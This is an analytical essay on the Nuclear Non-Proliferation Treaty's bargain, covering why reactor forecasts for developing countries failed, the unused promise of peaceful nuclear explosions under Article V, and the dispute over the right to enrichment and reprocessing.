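Strout (1977), writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, identified several of the mistakes at the time in *The Future of Nuclear Power in the Developing Countries* and thought that the IAEA expected too much growth. The agency projected that India's electricity output would rise by 13.3 percent a year in the 1970s, which by its own method implied economic growth of about 9.5 percent a year. India's economy actually grew by roughly 3 percent a year. By fitting a curve across countries, the agency's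 staff also assumed that poor countries would industrialize as rich ones had. Strout pointed out that most developing countries imported steel, aluminium, cement and fertilizer, which take a great deal of energy to make, and were making little progress towards producing enough of their own.

Cost was a harder problem than the survey had suggested. A reactor is expensive to build and cheap to run, so the comparison with oil depends heavily on the discount rate. Governments could borrow at roughly 8 percent, but capital is scarce in poor countries, and Strout considered 15 to 20 percent a better estimate of what the same money could earn elsewhere. Under more cautious assumptions about construction costs, a 600-megawatt reactor broke even with an oil-fired plant when oil cost $6.90 a barrel at a discount rate of 8 percent, $9.40 at 15 percent and $11.40 at 20 percent, all in 1974 dollars. Oil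 delivered to a power station in 1976 cost about $11.50, so at the highest rate a reactor was only slightly cheaper than oil even after the oil shock. When the oil price collapsed in 1986, crude sold for about $6 or $7 in 1974 dollars.

These calculations also assumed that a reactor would produce 60 percent of its maximum output over the year. In 1974 only six countries had managed this. At 50 percent output and a 20 percent discount rate, the smallest reactor worth building rose to 850 megawatts, too large for most developing countries' grids.

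Many countries' grids were too small for nuclear power from the start. If one power station supplies a large part of a country's electricity, its shutdown causes blackouts. Falls gives Jamaica's expected peak demand in 1980 as 650 to 810 megawatts and Bangladesh's as 640 to 1,000, so a single 600-megawatt reactor would have met most of the peak demand in either country. Manufacturers told the survey team that they had practically no interest in building reactors smaller than 400 to 600 megawatts. Strout noted that 19 of the countries in the agency's 1974 forecast would adopt nuclear power only if reactors of 150 or 200 megawatts came on the market, which did not happen.

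Countries also had to borrow the money to build reactors. The survey estimated that the 14 countries would need between $12.4 billion and $15.2 billion in foreign exchange for new thermal power stations and nuclear fuel. Strout argued that if nuclear power really is the cheapest option, a country that can't afford it can afford the alternatives even less. That holds over a plant's whole life, but an oil-fired station costs much less in its first years, and a government short of foreign exchange may not be able to wait for the savings. In the Philippines, for example, higher oil prices should have made reactors more attractive, but the IAEA reported that they had hurt the economy so much that the government cut its nuclear plans and turned to conservation, dams and geothermal energy. In the 1980s a debt crisis stopped much of the borrowing that such projects depended on, especially in Latin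 America.

The forecasters also had an interest in high forecasts. Promoting nuclear energy was one of the IAEA's main purposes. The agency funded the survey together with two development banks, the West German government and three American agencies, among them the Atomic Energy Commission and the Export-Import Bank, which finances the sale of American goods abroad. Canada, France, Britain and other countries with reactor industries lent experts for free. The governments under study also favoured high forecasts. Turkey expected a peak demand of 14,600 megawatts in 1990, compared with the survey staff's 9,200, and Bangladesh expected 4,500, compared with the staff's 1,690. Strout cites a consulting firm's judgement that the IAEA had chosen the assumptions most favourable to nuclear power.

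But self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because disinterested people also got it wrong. Strout cut the agency's 1974 forecast for developing countries in 2000 from 530 gigawatts to 286. He expected coal and gas to replace 138 gigawatts of the difference and thought nobody would need the other 106. The countries in the forecast, which excluded Eastern Europe, had about 25 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000, so Strout's figure was still more than ten times the actual capacity.

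Rich countries had far better data, but their forecasts were little better. Goodman and Krymm, in *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, collected successive forecasts of American nuclear capacity in 1980. The 1962 forecast was 40 gigawatts, the 1970 forecast was 150, and the 1974 forecast was 102. The United States had about 52 gigawatts in 1980, so the oldest forecast was the closest. Goodman and Krymm described such estimates as "a function of the optimism of the forecaster and of the date". Their own reference case for the world in 2000 was 3,600 gigawatts, ten times the actual capacity.

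Later forecasters took more care to count only firm plans but still counted too many. In 2010 the International Peace Institute, using figures from the nuclear industry's association, listed eight countries with fairly firm plans to build their first power reactors within about a decade (Kazakhstan had run one before). The United Arab Emirates and Belarus have since opened theirs, and Turkey and Egypt have started building. The other four, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Thailand and Vietnam, have no power reactor in operation.

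### Who got reactors

The countries that got reactors were mostly not those that had joined the treaty to get them. By the IAEA's count, five developing countries had nuclear power stations in operation in March 1977: Argentina, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, India and Pakistan. Argentina, India and Pakistan were outside the NPT. Argentina joined in 1995, and the other two never have. By 2000 Brazil, Mexico, Hungary, Romania, South Korea, Taiwan and Slovenia, formerly part of Yugoslavia, also had reactors. So did South Africa and China, which the IAEA's list had omitted. Several of these countries had started building before they joined the treaty.

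Most of these countries had a fairly large grid, an industrial base and a supplier with a political reason to help. The Soviet Union built most of the reactors in Eastern Europe. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found strong support for his argument that suppliers use this help to strengthen allies and other useful friends, and very little for the idea that concern for nonproliferation decides who receives it. If he is right, a country could improve its chances of getting a reactor much more by befriending the United States or the Soviet Union than by signing the NPT.

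There were exceptions. Canada, embarrassed by India's nuclear explosion of 1974, insisted that South Korea ratify the treaty before it would supply a reactor, and South Korea did so in April 1975. A 1978 US law required customers to accept international inspection of all their nuclear activities, though Shaker notes that it did not require them to join the treaty. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agree on common rules, adopted the same condition. Very few countries outside the NPT would accept such inspections, so reactors at last became a benefit mainly for members, but by then the market had shrunk so much that few members were looking for one.

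### The sales that the US–India agreement was to bring

India was the main country this rule shut out, and the decision to exempt India produced another forecast. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to reopen nuclear trade, although India had nuclear weapons and had not signed the NPT. India promised to separate its civilian and military plants and to let the IAEA inspect the civilian ones. Congress changed American law in 2006, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule in September 2008, and the two governments signed the final agreement that October.

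Supporters in Washington presented the U.S.-India nuclear agreement partly as a business opportunity. Condoleezza Rice, the Secretary of State, wrote in 2006 that India planned to import eight reactors by 2012 and that winning just two of the contracts would mean thousands of American jobs. In 2008 India's government gave the United States a letter of intent to buy at least 10,000 megawatts of capacity from American companies.

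By the start of 2026 American companies had sold India no reactors. They came closest with a plan for six at Kovvada, on the east coast, but the manufacturer, Westinghouse, filed for bankruptcy in 2017. They were also deterred by a 2010 Indian law that let a plant's operator claim compensation from its suppliers after an accident, which Parliament replaced only in December 2025. France, which had hoped to build six large reactors at Jaitapur, had sold none either. Russia was the exception. Its state-owned supplier has started work on four more reactors at Kudankulam, where it already had a project before the agreement.

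India did benefit, but mainly by importing uranium, which raised the output of reactors that had been running well below capacity for lack of fuel. The American government also got the closer ties with India that it wanted as a counterweight to China. The prediction about reactor sales had helped to win votes in Congress, where jobs were a more persuasive argument than supplying uranium to Indian power stations.

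### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

Suppliers delivered few power stations to developing countries, but they supplied training, research reactors, equipment and advice. If this help made nuclear weapons easier to build, the bargain would have worked against its purpose.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) statistically analysed 2,470 cases of civilian nuclear assistance, nearly all between two governments, and found that countries that received more help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one. This was true even of help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. He argues that such help lowers the expected cost of a weapons programme, and so makes one more tempting.

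*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) responded to the article in the same journal. Kroenig's own research concerns a much smaller category of help, which he calls sensitive: help designing a weapon, the transfer of a significant quantity of bomb material, or help building a plant for enrichment or reprocessing, the two processes that can make such material. Six suppliers gave this kind of help to twelve recipients. If only sensitive help is dangerous, suppliers can keep most of the promise in Article IV of the NPT without much risk.

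Two political scientists studied the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which other researchers had largely ignored, using every national project the agency ran from 1972 to 2010. Countries with weapons programmes took part in more projects than others, and in many more that concerned the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel. The link between fuel-cycle projects and weapons programmes remained after the researchers controlled for other influences. The agency spent only about $6.6 million on such projects in 2010, less than 6 percent of the programme, but even a little expert help can matter. The agency supported uranium prospecting in North Korea, and one former inspector told the researchers that all the uranium in Pakistan's weapons programme came from sources developed with the agency's help. The researchers allow that the causation may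 run both ways, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for help with uranium.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, examined power stations instead of assistance. He counted a country as having a nuclear energy programme if it was generating nuclear electricity or building reactors to do so. These countries were not significantly more likely than others to start a weapons programme, or to get the bomb if they did start one.

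Miller accepts that reactors bring skills and material that a weapons programme can use, but argues that they also create two political obstacles. A country that buys reactors deals constantly with foreign companies, has large visible sites and usually accepts inspectors, so other governments are more likely to find out about a secret weapons project. It also has more to lose, because suppliers can cut off its fuel and equipment. He attributes both obstacles largely to governments, above all the American one, that worried about the danger of reactors from the beginning and acted on that worry.

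These findings conflict less than they appear to, because they cover different cases. India received its CIRUS reactor as assistance, without inspections and well before it had a power station. A commercial reactor of the 1980s came with inspectors and a fuel contract that the supplier could cancel. Fuhrmann's data include both kinds of deal, while Miller's measure covers only countries that went as far as building power stations.

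### Why the numbers are hard to read

All these studies face the problem of selection effects. States choose whether to join a treaty or ask for help, and their reasons may also explain what they do afterwards.

Comparing a treaty's members with non-members can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 80 of 100 states have no interest in nuclear weapons and 20 are tempted. All 80 uninterested states join a treaty, as do 10 of the tempted ones. The treaty has no effect, and half of the tempted states in each group start weapons programmes. Then 5 of the 90 members have a programme, or about 6 percent, compared with 5 of the 10 non-members, or 50 percent. The treaty appears to cut the risk by almost nine tenths, but the difference arises only because the uninterested states all joined.

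Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016, in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* They estimated each state's willingness to take on treaty commitments and allowed for it when comparing members with non-members. Members of the NPT were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, so Fuhrmann and Lupu concluded that the treaty restrains states as well as attracting those already restrained. This is much better evidence than a simple comparison, but the estimates can only use what researchers can observe. South Africa secretly built several bombs and dismantled them before it joined in 1991, and it did not admit to having had them until 1993.

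Other gaps are harder to close. Only a couple of dozen states have ever seriously pursued nuclear weapons, so reclassifying two or three cases can change a result. Governments hide such programmes, and historians disagree about when some began. The most important gap here is that these studies measure what states received but not what each government expected when it signed. Researchers would need both to find out whether a disappointing forecast weakened the bargain, and nobody has a reliable record of those expectations.

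### Why members stayed without reactors

The dates when states joined are some evidence of their motives. Goldschmidt reports that 40 states without nuclear weapons had ratified when the treaty took effect in March 1970, and that the total had reached 111 by the end of 1979. It is now about 190, so some 80 states joined after the market for reactors had slumped. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1975 and the end of the century, and new construction worldwide fell steeply in the 1980s. The states that joined after 1979 are therefore very unlikely to have done so in the expectation of getting power stations.

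But many of them gave up nothing either. They were small countries, or new ones that emerged from the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, and most had no realistic prospect of building a bomb. Their military option, w in the formula, was worth almost nothing, so they would join for a very small benefit. Countries that could realistically have built a bomb are more informative.

Egypt and North Korea both joined the treaty hoping to get power reactors. Egypt signed in 1968 but delayed ratifying, partly because Israel would not join. It ratified in 1981, when it wanted foreign help with an ambitious nuclear power programme. The Soviet Union persuaded North Korea to join in 1985 by promising to supply power reactors. Neither country received the reactors it had hoped for. In 1994 the United States offered North Korea two reactors in return for freezing its plutonium programme, but these were never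 finished. Egypt has stayed in the treaty, though it has often complained, and began building its first power reactor, with Russian help, in 2022. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The value of the promised electricity fell short in both Egypt and North Korea, so it can't explain the difference between them. Their security situations explain it better. Egypt had made peace with Israel in 1979 and risked losing American aid. North Korea faced the United States and a much richer South Korea, and had lost its Soviet protector by 1991. The missing reactors gave North Korea a grievance, but its government was already working on plutonium while it waited for them.

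South Korea and Taiwan, among the most capable countries, both worked towards nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and the United States, their ally, made both stop. It could threaten their electricity as well as their defence, since both were building their power systems around American reactors. In South Korea, American officials used the financing of a reactor as leverage. This is the second obstacle that Miller describes. It suggests that reactors did more for the treaty after delivery than as an inducement to join. Iraq and Libya, which pursued weapons as members of the treaty, had no power reactors that suppliers could use to put pressure on them. If that pattern is general, the failure of the forecasts did some harm after all, by leaving suppliers without leverage over many members. Four countries are too few to settle the point, particularly as South Korea and Taiwan also depended on American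 troops or arms.

The promise of assistance mattered little to states that could do without it, such as West Germany, Japan and Italy. According to Goldschmidt, their parliaments debated at length whether the treaty would handicap their industries, and they ratified only in 1975 and 1976. One of the last obstacles disappeared in 1975, when France, which hadn't signed, agreed to follow the treaty's export rules so that French companies could not undercut theirs. The three states required that the limits do them little harm. They also had American protection, without which forgoing nuclear weapons would have been much harder to accept.

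Some scholars give more weight to norms, the shared expectation that a respectable state doesn't build nuclear weapons. This would explain why states kept joining the treaty when they had little to gain, and why Argentina and Brazil no longer wanted to be outside it once they had civilian governments and better relations with each other. The explanation is hard to test separately because the same states were also becoming safer. Suppliers applied the norm unevenly in 2008, when they gave India, a country with nuclear weapons, the access to reactors and fuel that other states had got by renouncing such weapons. This reduced members' advantage in access to reactors, and if they had been staying in the treaty mainly for that advantage, some should have threatened to leave. Many protested that the exemption was unfair, but none withdrew.

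## Peaceful nuclear explosions, a promised benefit that was never used

Besides help with reactors, Article V of the NPT promised members without nuclear weapons a share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. In the 1960s, engineers hoped to use these explosions to dig canals and harbours and free natural gas from rock. Some developing countries eventually got reactors, but no country ever received an explosion under Article V, and the technology proved to have almost no value outside the Soviet Union.

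### What engineers expected

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission set up a programme to find civilian uses for nuclear explosives. It named the programme Plowshare, after the biblical prophecy that nations will beat their swords into plowshares. The main attraction was price. A thermonuclear explosive gets most of its energy by fusing light elements, which are cheap, and needs only a small fission bomb to set it off, so a much bigger explosion costs only a little more. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program*, the commission's projected charges to industry in 1964 were $350,000 for a 10-kiloton explosion and $600,000 for a 2,000-kiloton one, which is 200 times as powerful. A kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.

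Prices like these favoured enormous projects. In 1958 the commission accepted a plan to blast a harbour out of the Alaskan coast at Cape Thompson with five explosions, but dropped it in 1962 after the local Inupiat and conservationists objected. California's highway department and a railway company studied using 22 explosions to cut a pass through the Bristol Mountains for a motorway and a rail line. The largest plan was for a sea-level canal across Central America to replace the Panama Canal. Between 1962 and 1968 Plowshare set off six test explosions in Nevada to learn how to dig craters. The biggest, Sedan, had a yield of 104 kilotons and left a hole about 390 metres wide and 100 metres deep. It spread radioactive dust as far as Iowa and South Dakota.

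Fallout and cost kept the canal from being built. In December 1970 a commission appointed by President Lyndon Johnson said it was confident that nuclear excavation would work someday, but advised the government not to base any decision about the canal on that method.

Natural gas looked more promising, because the explosion would stay deep underground. It would shatter rock that held gas too tightly for an ordinary well, letting the gas flow out through the cracks. Industry and government carried out three such tests, in New Mexico in 1967 and in Colorado in 1969 and 1973. More gas came out, but it contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, the method would have been commercially viable without this contamination. But the U.S. Department of Energy reports that the gas programme had cost about $82 million by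 1974, and that 25 years of production would have recovered only 15 to 40 percent of that. Meanwhile, companies were learning to crack the rock by pumping in fluid under pressure.

The 1973 explosion was the last of Plowshare's 27 tests, and the government closed the programme a few years later. In *Nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes*, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the weapons laboratory that started Plowshare, blames waning interest from industry and public concern about the environment. A reviewer of Kaufman's *Project Plowshare* says the main obstacle was the limits on nuclear testing, along with cost overruns and the commission's repeated failure to predict what its tests would do.

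### The larger Soviet programme

The Soviet Union began later and carried out far more explosions. In *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*, Nordyke (1998) counts 122 between 1965 and 1988, for 13 purposes. He had worked at Livermore and was sympathetic to the idea, but he reports the failures in detail.

The first explosion, Chagan, threw up a dam across a dry riverbed in Kazakhstan and made a reservoir from which cattle still drank in the 1990s. About a fifth of its radioactive products escaped into the air, and American and Japanese instruments detected some of them over Japan. Soviet planners then turned to a canal that would carry water south from the Pechora River towards the shrinking Caspian Sea. They proposed to dig 65 kilometres of it with several hundred nuclear explosives, which they expected to cost a third to a half as much as ordinary digging. In 1971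 they set off three test explosions on the southern part of the route. These made a trench 700 metres long, but its wet sides slumped until it was only 10 to 15 metres deep. Sweden and the United States detected the fallout and protested. By the mid-1980s the government had largely abandoned the canal, mainly because of worries about the environmental effects of moving so much water.

Underground uses did better. Soviet engineers set off 39 explosions to map the deep structure of the Earth's crust from the shock waves and 25 to hollow out storage space, mostly in salt. They also used five explosions to seal burning or runaway gas wells, and four worked. The first well, in Uzbekistan, had burned for almost three years and was losing 12 million cubic metres of gas a day. At one oilfield, production rose about 40 percent above earlier projections, but at another the oil became so contaminated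 that regional refineries refused it. A technical report by Nordyke, also called *The Soviet program for peaceful uses of nuclear explosions*, concludes that the mapping and some of the oil work seem to have been worth their cost.

The civilian value of these explosions wasn't quite zero, but the successes came in a huge, thinly populated country where the customers were government ministries and local people had little chance to object. The successful projects also had little in common with the canals and harbours that had made other governments want the technology.

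### Why the NPT banned the explosives and promised the benefits

A nuclear explosive that can dig a harbour can also destroy a city. The Atomic Energy Commission acknowledged this in 1957, when it decided to run Plowshare in secret because the designs were so close to those of weapons. The overlap was even greater for a country without nuclear weapons. Excavation required cleaner, thermonuclear explosives, so a country building its own would first have to make a fission bomb to trigger them.

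By the end of 1966, Goldschmidt writes, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that nobody could technically distinguish peaceful nuclear explosives from weapons. They therefore wanted the NPT to forbid states without nuclear weapons from making any nuclear explosive. This restriction was new. Earlier contracts for nuclear supplies had ruled out military use but had not mentioned explosions, and the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which banned nuclear weapons from Latin America in 1967, allowed peaceful explosions under certain conditions.

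The ban came when both superpowers were spending heavily on peaceful explosions and the benefits were getting a great deal of publicity. India and Brazil argued that every state should be free to develop its own. Timerbaev's *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999) traces how the promise in Article V grew out of this dispute, which he watched as a Soviet diplomat. The first drafts of the NPT, in 1965, did not mention peaceful explosions. In March 1967 the United States offered to carry them out for other countries if they ever became practical, while keeping control of the devices. The draft of August 1967 put this offer in the preamble, where it was not binding. Mexico then proposed an article that would make it an obligation. Under Mexico's text, in the National Security Archive's *The Mexican Amendments*, suppliers could not withhold the service because of "extraneous considerations".

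The final article omits that phrase. It promises members the "potential benefits from any peaceful applications of nuclear explosions", with the charge for the device kept as low as possible. If there turned out to be no benefits, the suppliers would owe nothing. Article V also calls for an international body to provide the service and for negotiations on a special agreement to begin as soon as possible after the treaty takes effect. These commitments were firmer because they did not depend on whether the explosions proved useful.

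### How the promise lapsed

In the autumn of 1968, before the treaty was in force, the UN General Assembly recommended a study of how the IAEA might run a service for peaceful explosions. The following July the agency's Board concluded that international observation of them was within its competence. Sweden wanted a separate UN body to license explosions, but the Soviet Union insisted on the IAEA. Experts met in late 1970, and in June 1972 the Board approved guidelines for observers, whose task would be to make sure that a peaceful explosion did not help the host country obtain a weapon.

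The United States conducted its last civil test in May 1973, but the IAEA continued its work. In September 1974 its Board set up a unit in the secretariat to study the technical, economic and legal aspects of peaceful explosions. The treaty's members agreed in 1975 that the IAEA was the right body to provide the service, but the special agreement was never concluded. Mexico, which had done most to get Article V into the treaty, had already drawn attention to the missing agreement in 1974. It recirculated what the American and Soviet delegates had said about such an agreement six years earlier, in the United Nations' *General and complete disarmament* (1974). In 1980 Goldschmidt called Article V a dead letter.

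Timerbaev reports that no state ever formally asked for a peaceful nuclear explosion, and attributes this to fear of contamination and the lack of a convincing need. The historian William Burr, quoted in Gilinsky's *More on nuclear treaties* (2024), instead blames the American policy of treating all nuclear explosives as weapons with the same risks. Timerbaev's account fits the record better, since in one case the supplier was willing but the customer had no use for the explosion. In early 1969 the United States agreed to study a harbour that Australia was considering at Cape Keraudren, on its north-west coast, but the two governments stopped in March because the project made too little economic sense.

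The test ban of 1963 was also a legal obstacle, because it forbids even underground explosions that send radioactive debris across a border. The Soviet Union had difficulty complying even on its vast territory, at sites in Kazakhstan and the Urals, and a small country digging a canal would have had almost no chance of doing so. When the United States made its offer in March 1967, it acknowledged that the 1963 treaty would have to be amended. Its parties never amended it, so much of what Article V promised remained unlawful.

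### What the peaceful label allowed

Governments used civilian explosions as an excuse before anyone had carried one out. In November 1949, shortly after the first Soviet bomb test, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Vishinsky, told the UN that his country was using atomic energy to blow up mountains and change the course of rivers. The Soviet Union did no such work until 1965. In 1958 a Soviet official called Plowshare a cover for continued weapons tests. Gilinsky recalls that in 1964 Livermore's director told him and other young scientists that Plowshare's real purpose was to make the public comfortable with nuclear explosives, so that a president could use them more easily in war. This is one man's memory of a conversation sixty years earlier, and the engineers were genuinely enthusiastic about canals.

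The label did the most damage in 1974, when India set off a nuclear device and called the test peaceful. India had promised to use the Canadian reactor that made the plutonium only for peaceful purposes. Because peaceful explosions were a recognized category, mentioned in the NPT itself, India could maintain that it had kept its word. Its government had been thinking about weapons for years. According to American records in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi opposed the NPT because she believed that India, with China and Pakistan as neighbours, had to keep open the option of making nuclear weapons. India would probably have tested a device without the label, but the label made the test easier to defend and made it harder for Canada to prove a breach of contract.

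Brazil and Argentina claimed the same right. García Robles told the Mexican government in *Report of the Representative of Mexico, Ambassador Alfonso García Robles* (1968) that both countries' delegates saw the NPT's value but would not support it while it banned peaceful explosions. Brazil also called the treaty an affront to its sovereignty. Wrobel writes in *Brazil, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Latin America as a Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone* that the right to such explosions became "a question of principle". This left each country free in principle to build a nuclear device for about two decades, which gave the other reason to worry that it might.

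### How the 1996 test ban closed the question

When governments began negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1994, nobody was conducting peaceful explosions. The Soviet programme had ended when Mikhail Gorbachev halted all nuclear tests. The United States held that any peaceful explosion could advance weapons research and that a full ban had to include such explosions. Nearly every other delegation agreed, but China did not.

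Johnson, who reported on the talks from Geneva and supported the complete ban, describes them in *Unfinished Business* (2009). China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous country with little energy and few minerals per person could not permanently give up a promising technology. China proposed that only the nuclear powers should carry out peaceful explosions, under strict monitoring. India, which saw a chance to embarrass a rival, suggested including any state that had already conducted one, which would have added only India. Iran proposed allowing an explosion in exceptional cases if four fifths of the parties approved.

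Several delegations liked Iran's idea because they assumed that no request would ever win the large number of votes required. Campaigners persuaded them that it was still dangerous, because a state preparing a request would have to show that its device gave no military benefit, and its weapons laboratories could use this requirement to justify designing devices for years. Mexico was interested at first but then opposed the proposal, suggesting that a future amendment could reopen the question instead.

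In June 1996 China said it would accept a temporary ban on peaceful nuclear explosions, and Canada and China worked out the wording. The treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, but under Article VIII a party may ask a review conference to consider peaceful ones. The first such conference is due ten years after the treaty takes effect. It can recommend an amendment, which a separate amendment conference must then approve. Both conferences must act by consensus, so a single state can block the change at either stage. China could tell its public that it had not given up the technology permanently, and the other states conceded almost nothing.

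The test-ban treaty has not entered into force because some of the 44 named states that must ratify it have refused. It still settled what remained of Article V, because in 2000 the NPT's members agreed to interpret the article in light of the test ban.

### Why the NPT lost so little

One explanation is that few governments had counted on the explosions. Many had national plans that listed reactors with capacities and dates, but most of those interested in explosions had at best an idea for a harbour or a canal. The lack of requests supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a government that expects a refusal may not ask.

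The United States lost interest in peaceful explosions, so members could not complain that it was keeping a useful tool for itself. But the Soviet Union went on using them for 15 years after the Americans stopped, and Article V allowed members to arrange an explosion directly with a supplier. Other governments knew of the Soviet programme because its scientists had described some of their work to IAEA panels in the early 1970s. Even so, none formally asked for an explosion, so the lack of demand must have mattered more than the lack of supply.

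In the formula for staying in a treaty, the ban on making explosives adds to the loss r, and Article V was meant to add to the gain a. Both additions disappeared when b, the value of the explosions, fell to almost nothing. The treaty might have been in more trouble if the engineers had been right. A country that wanted a canal would have had to invite a nuclear power to bury hundreds of bombs along the route, under that power's control and on its timetable. India and Brazil would then have been complaining about discrimination over something valuable.

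States may have had other reasons to belong, which can be tested by looking at those that stayed outside. If the ban on peaceful explosions had kept them out, they should have joined once the explosions proved worthless, which was fairly clear by the late 1970s. None of the three joined then. India stayed out because of its security and has never joined. It tested nuclear devices again in 1998 and this time called them weapons.

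Brazil and Argentina kept objecting to giving up peaceful nuclear explosions after the technology had lost its promise, because their objection was partly about equality. *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (2018) records that both considered the NPT discriminatory, and giving up even a worthless right can be humiliating when others keep it. Their relations with each other had to change before they would give it up. According to the Wilson Center's *The Brazilian Proposal to Renounce Peaceful Nuclear Explosions and the Argentine Response*, the two governments had been consulting on nuclear matters since 1980. In December 1983, weeks after Argentina announced that it could enrich uranium, Brazil's foreign minister suggested that they jointly renounce nuclear explosives. Argentina's incoming civilian government and Brazil's military president were both in favour, but officials in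 Brazil's nuclear programme had reservations about the timing and about how others might interpret the declaration. The presidents were to make the declaration at a meeting that never took place.

In September 1990 Fernando Collor, Brazil's first directly elected president since the dictatorship, threw a spadeful of lime on an intended nuclear test site in the Amazon. The next year he and President Carlos Menem of Argentina signed an agreement for their countries to inspect each other's nuclear plants. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, by which time no country had carried out a peaceful nuclear explosion for ten years.

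## The right to make nuclear fuel and the shortage that did not come

Peaceful nuclear explosions stopped mattering to the NPT once few governments wanted them. Fuel-making plants also proved far less valuable than governments had expected, yet treaty members still argue bitterly over the right to build them. Industrial countries insisted on that right in the 1960s, when they expected uranium to run short. The shortage never came, and for fifty years the United States has tried, with mixed success, to narrow the right.

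### How fuel plants can make bomb material

An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 from the natural 0.7 percent to the 3 to 5 percent that most power reactors need, usually by spinning uranium gas in rows of centrifuges. The same machines can also enrich uranium to weapons grade, about 90 percent. Enriching uranium to 4 percent takes about three quarters of the work needed to reach 90 percent, because the plant has the most unwanted material to remove at the start.

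Reprocessing, the other route to a bomb, extracts the plutonium that builds up in a reactor's fuel. *Nuclear Power and Nuclear Bombs* (Lovins, Lovins and Ross, 1980) explains that the fuel's radioactivity would otherwise keep the plutonium practically out of reach for at least a century. A reprocessing plant chops up the fuel and dissolves it behind heavy shielding, then separates the plutonium chemically. A government that has prepared the other parts of a weapon could turn the separated plutonium into a bomb within days or even hours, leaving almost no time to respond to an inspector's warning.

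Governments wanted plutonium mainly for the breeder, a reactor that makes more plutonium than it consumes. It makes the plutonium from uranium-238, which is over 99 percent of natural uranium and mostly goes unused in ordinary reactors. In principle, a breeder can get about fifty times as much energy from a tonne of uranium as an ordinary reactor can. Each new load of fuel needs plutonium extracted from the last one, so a country that planned on breeders also had to plan on reprocessing.

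### The expected shortage

The case for breeders rested on the huge forecasts of reactor capacity. At the rate reactors used uranium in 2000, the 3,600 gigawatts in Goodman and Krymm's reference case would have needed some 650,000 tonnes a year. Known deposits of cheap ore could not have supplied this for long, and Japan, West Germany and Italy had very little uranium of their own. The United States had plenty, but in 1971 President Richard Nixon made a working breeder by 1980 a national goal.

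Prices then seemed to confirm the forecasts. A pound of uranium oxide cost about $6 in 1973 and more than $40 in 1978. Westinghouse, which had promised its reactor customers uranium at around $10 a pound, announced in 1975 that it could not deliver.

| | Expected in the 1970s | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| World uranium demand in 2000 | about 650,000 tonnes, if capacity reached 3,600 gigawatts | about 64,000 tonnes |
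| Price of a pound of uranium oxide | over $40 in 1978, with further rises to come | about $7 at the end of 2000 |
| Breeders in 2000 | about 540 large ones worldwide, according to France's atomic energy commission | one of commercial scale, in Russia |

Adjusted for inflation, the price of uranium fell by more than 90%. The main reason was weak demand for reactors, but supply also grew because high prices had led prospectors to search for uranium, and they found rich deposits in Canada and Australia. After the Cold War, Russia also diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium into reactor fuel for American power stations. Known uranium resources would last about a century at the present rate of use.

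Breeders also turned out to be expensive and unreliable. The United States cancelled its demonstration plant in 1983. France closed Superphénix, the largest ever built, after about a decade in which it seldom ran. West Germany finished a breeder at Kalkar, never started it, and sold the site. Japan's Monju leaked sodium in 1995, a year after it first started up, and hardly ran again. Lovins and colleagues had pointed out in 1980 that even a successful programme would take well over a century to achieve the fiftyfold saving, because stocks of plutonium build up slowly. They argued that, for decades, ordinary reactors designed to use less uranium could save as much uranium for less money.

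### What Article IV lets a state build

West Germany, Japan and Italy read the NPT as allowing everything except a nuclear explosion. According to Goldschmidt, they included every stage of fuel-making, even those that yield bomb material. In the 1950s West Germany had promised its West European allies not to make plutonium or enrich uranium above 2.1 percent, but it now held that Article IV cancelled those limits. In March 1970, the week the NPT took effect, it signed an agreement with Britain and the Netherlands to enrich uranium jointly, in an enterprise called Urenco. West Germany also started up a pilot plutonium plant that year, and none of its allies objected.

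The opposing view is that Article IV's "inalienable right" comes with conditions. Robert Zarate, in a chapter of Sokolski's *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2010), finds three of them:

- Members exercise the right "without discrimination". Zarate connects this phrase with the treaty's preamble, which promises every member the benefits of nuclear technology. Others may therefore withhold a technology if they provide its benefits in some other way.
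- Members must also act in conformity with Articles I and II, which forbid helping a state without nuclear weapons to make them and forbid that state to seek such help.
- The third condition is conformity with Article III, on safeguards. Zarate argues that a state has no right to an activity that inspectors cannot effectively safeguard.

Article V is the best precedent for Zarate's proposal to treat enrichment and reprocessing as the drafters treated peaceful nuclear explosives, withholding the technology and sharing its benefits. Some delegates in the 1960s worried about fuel-making. Sweden's Alva Myrdal described the way to a bomb as "a long ladder with many rungs" and asked at which rung the treaty should block it. Sokolski (2007) adds in *Market-Fortified Nonproliferation* that Spain, Romania, Brazil and Mexico each tried and failed to write a right to the whole fuel cycle into the text.

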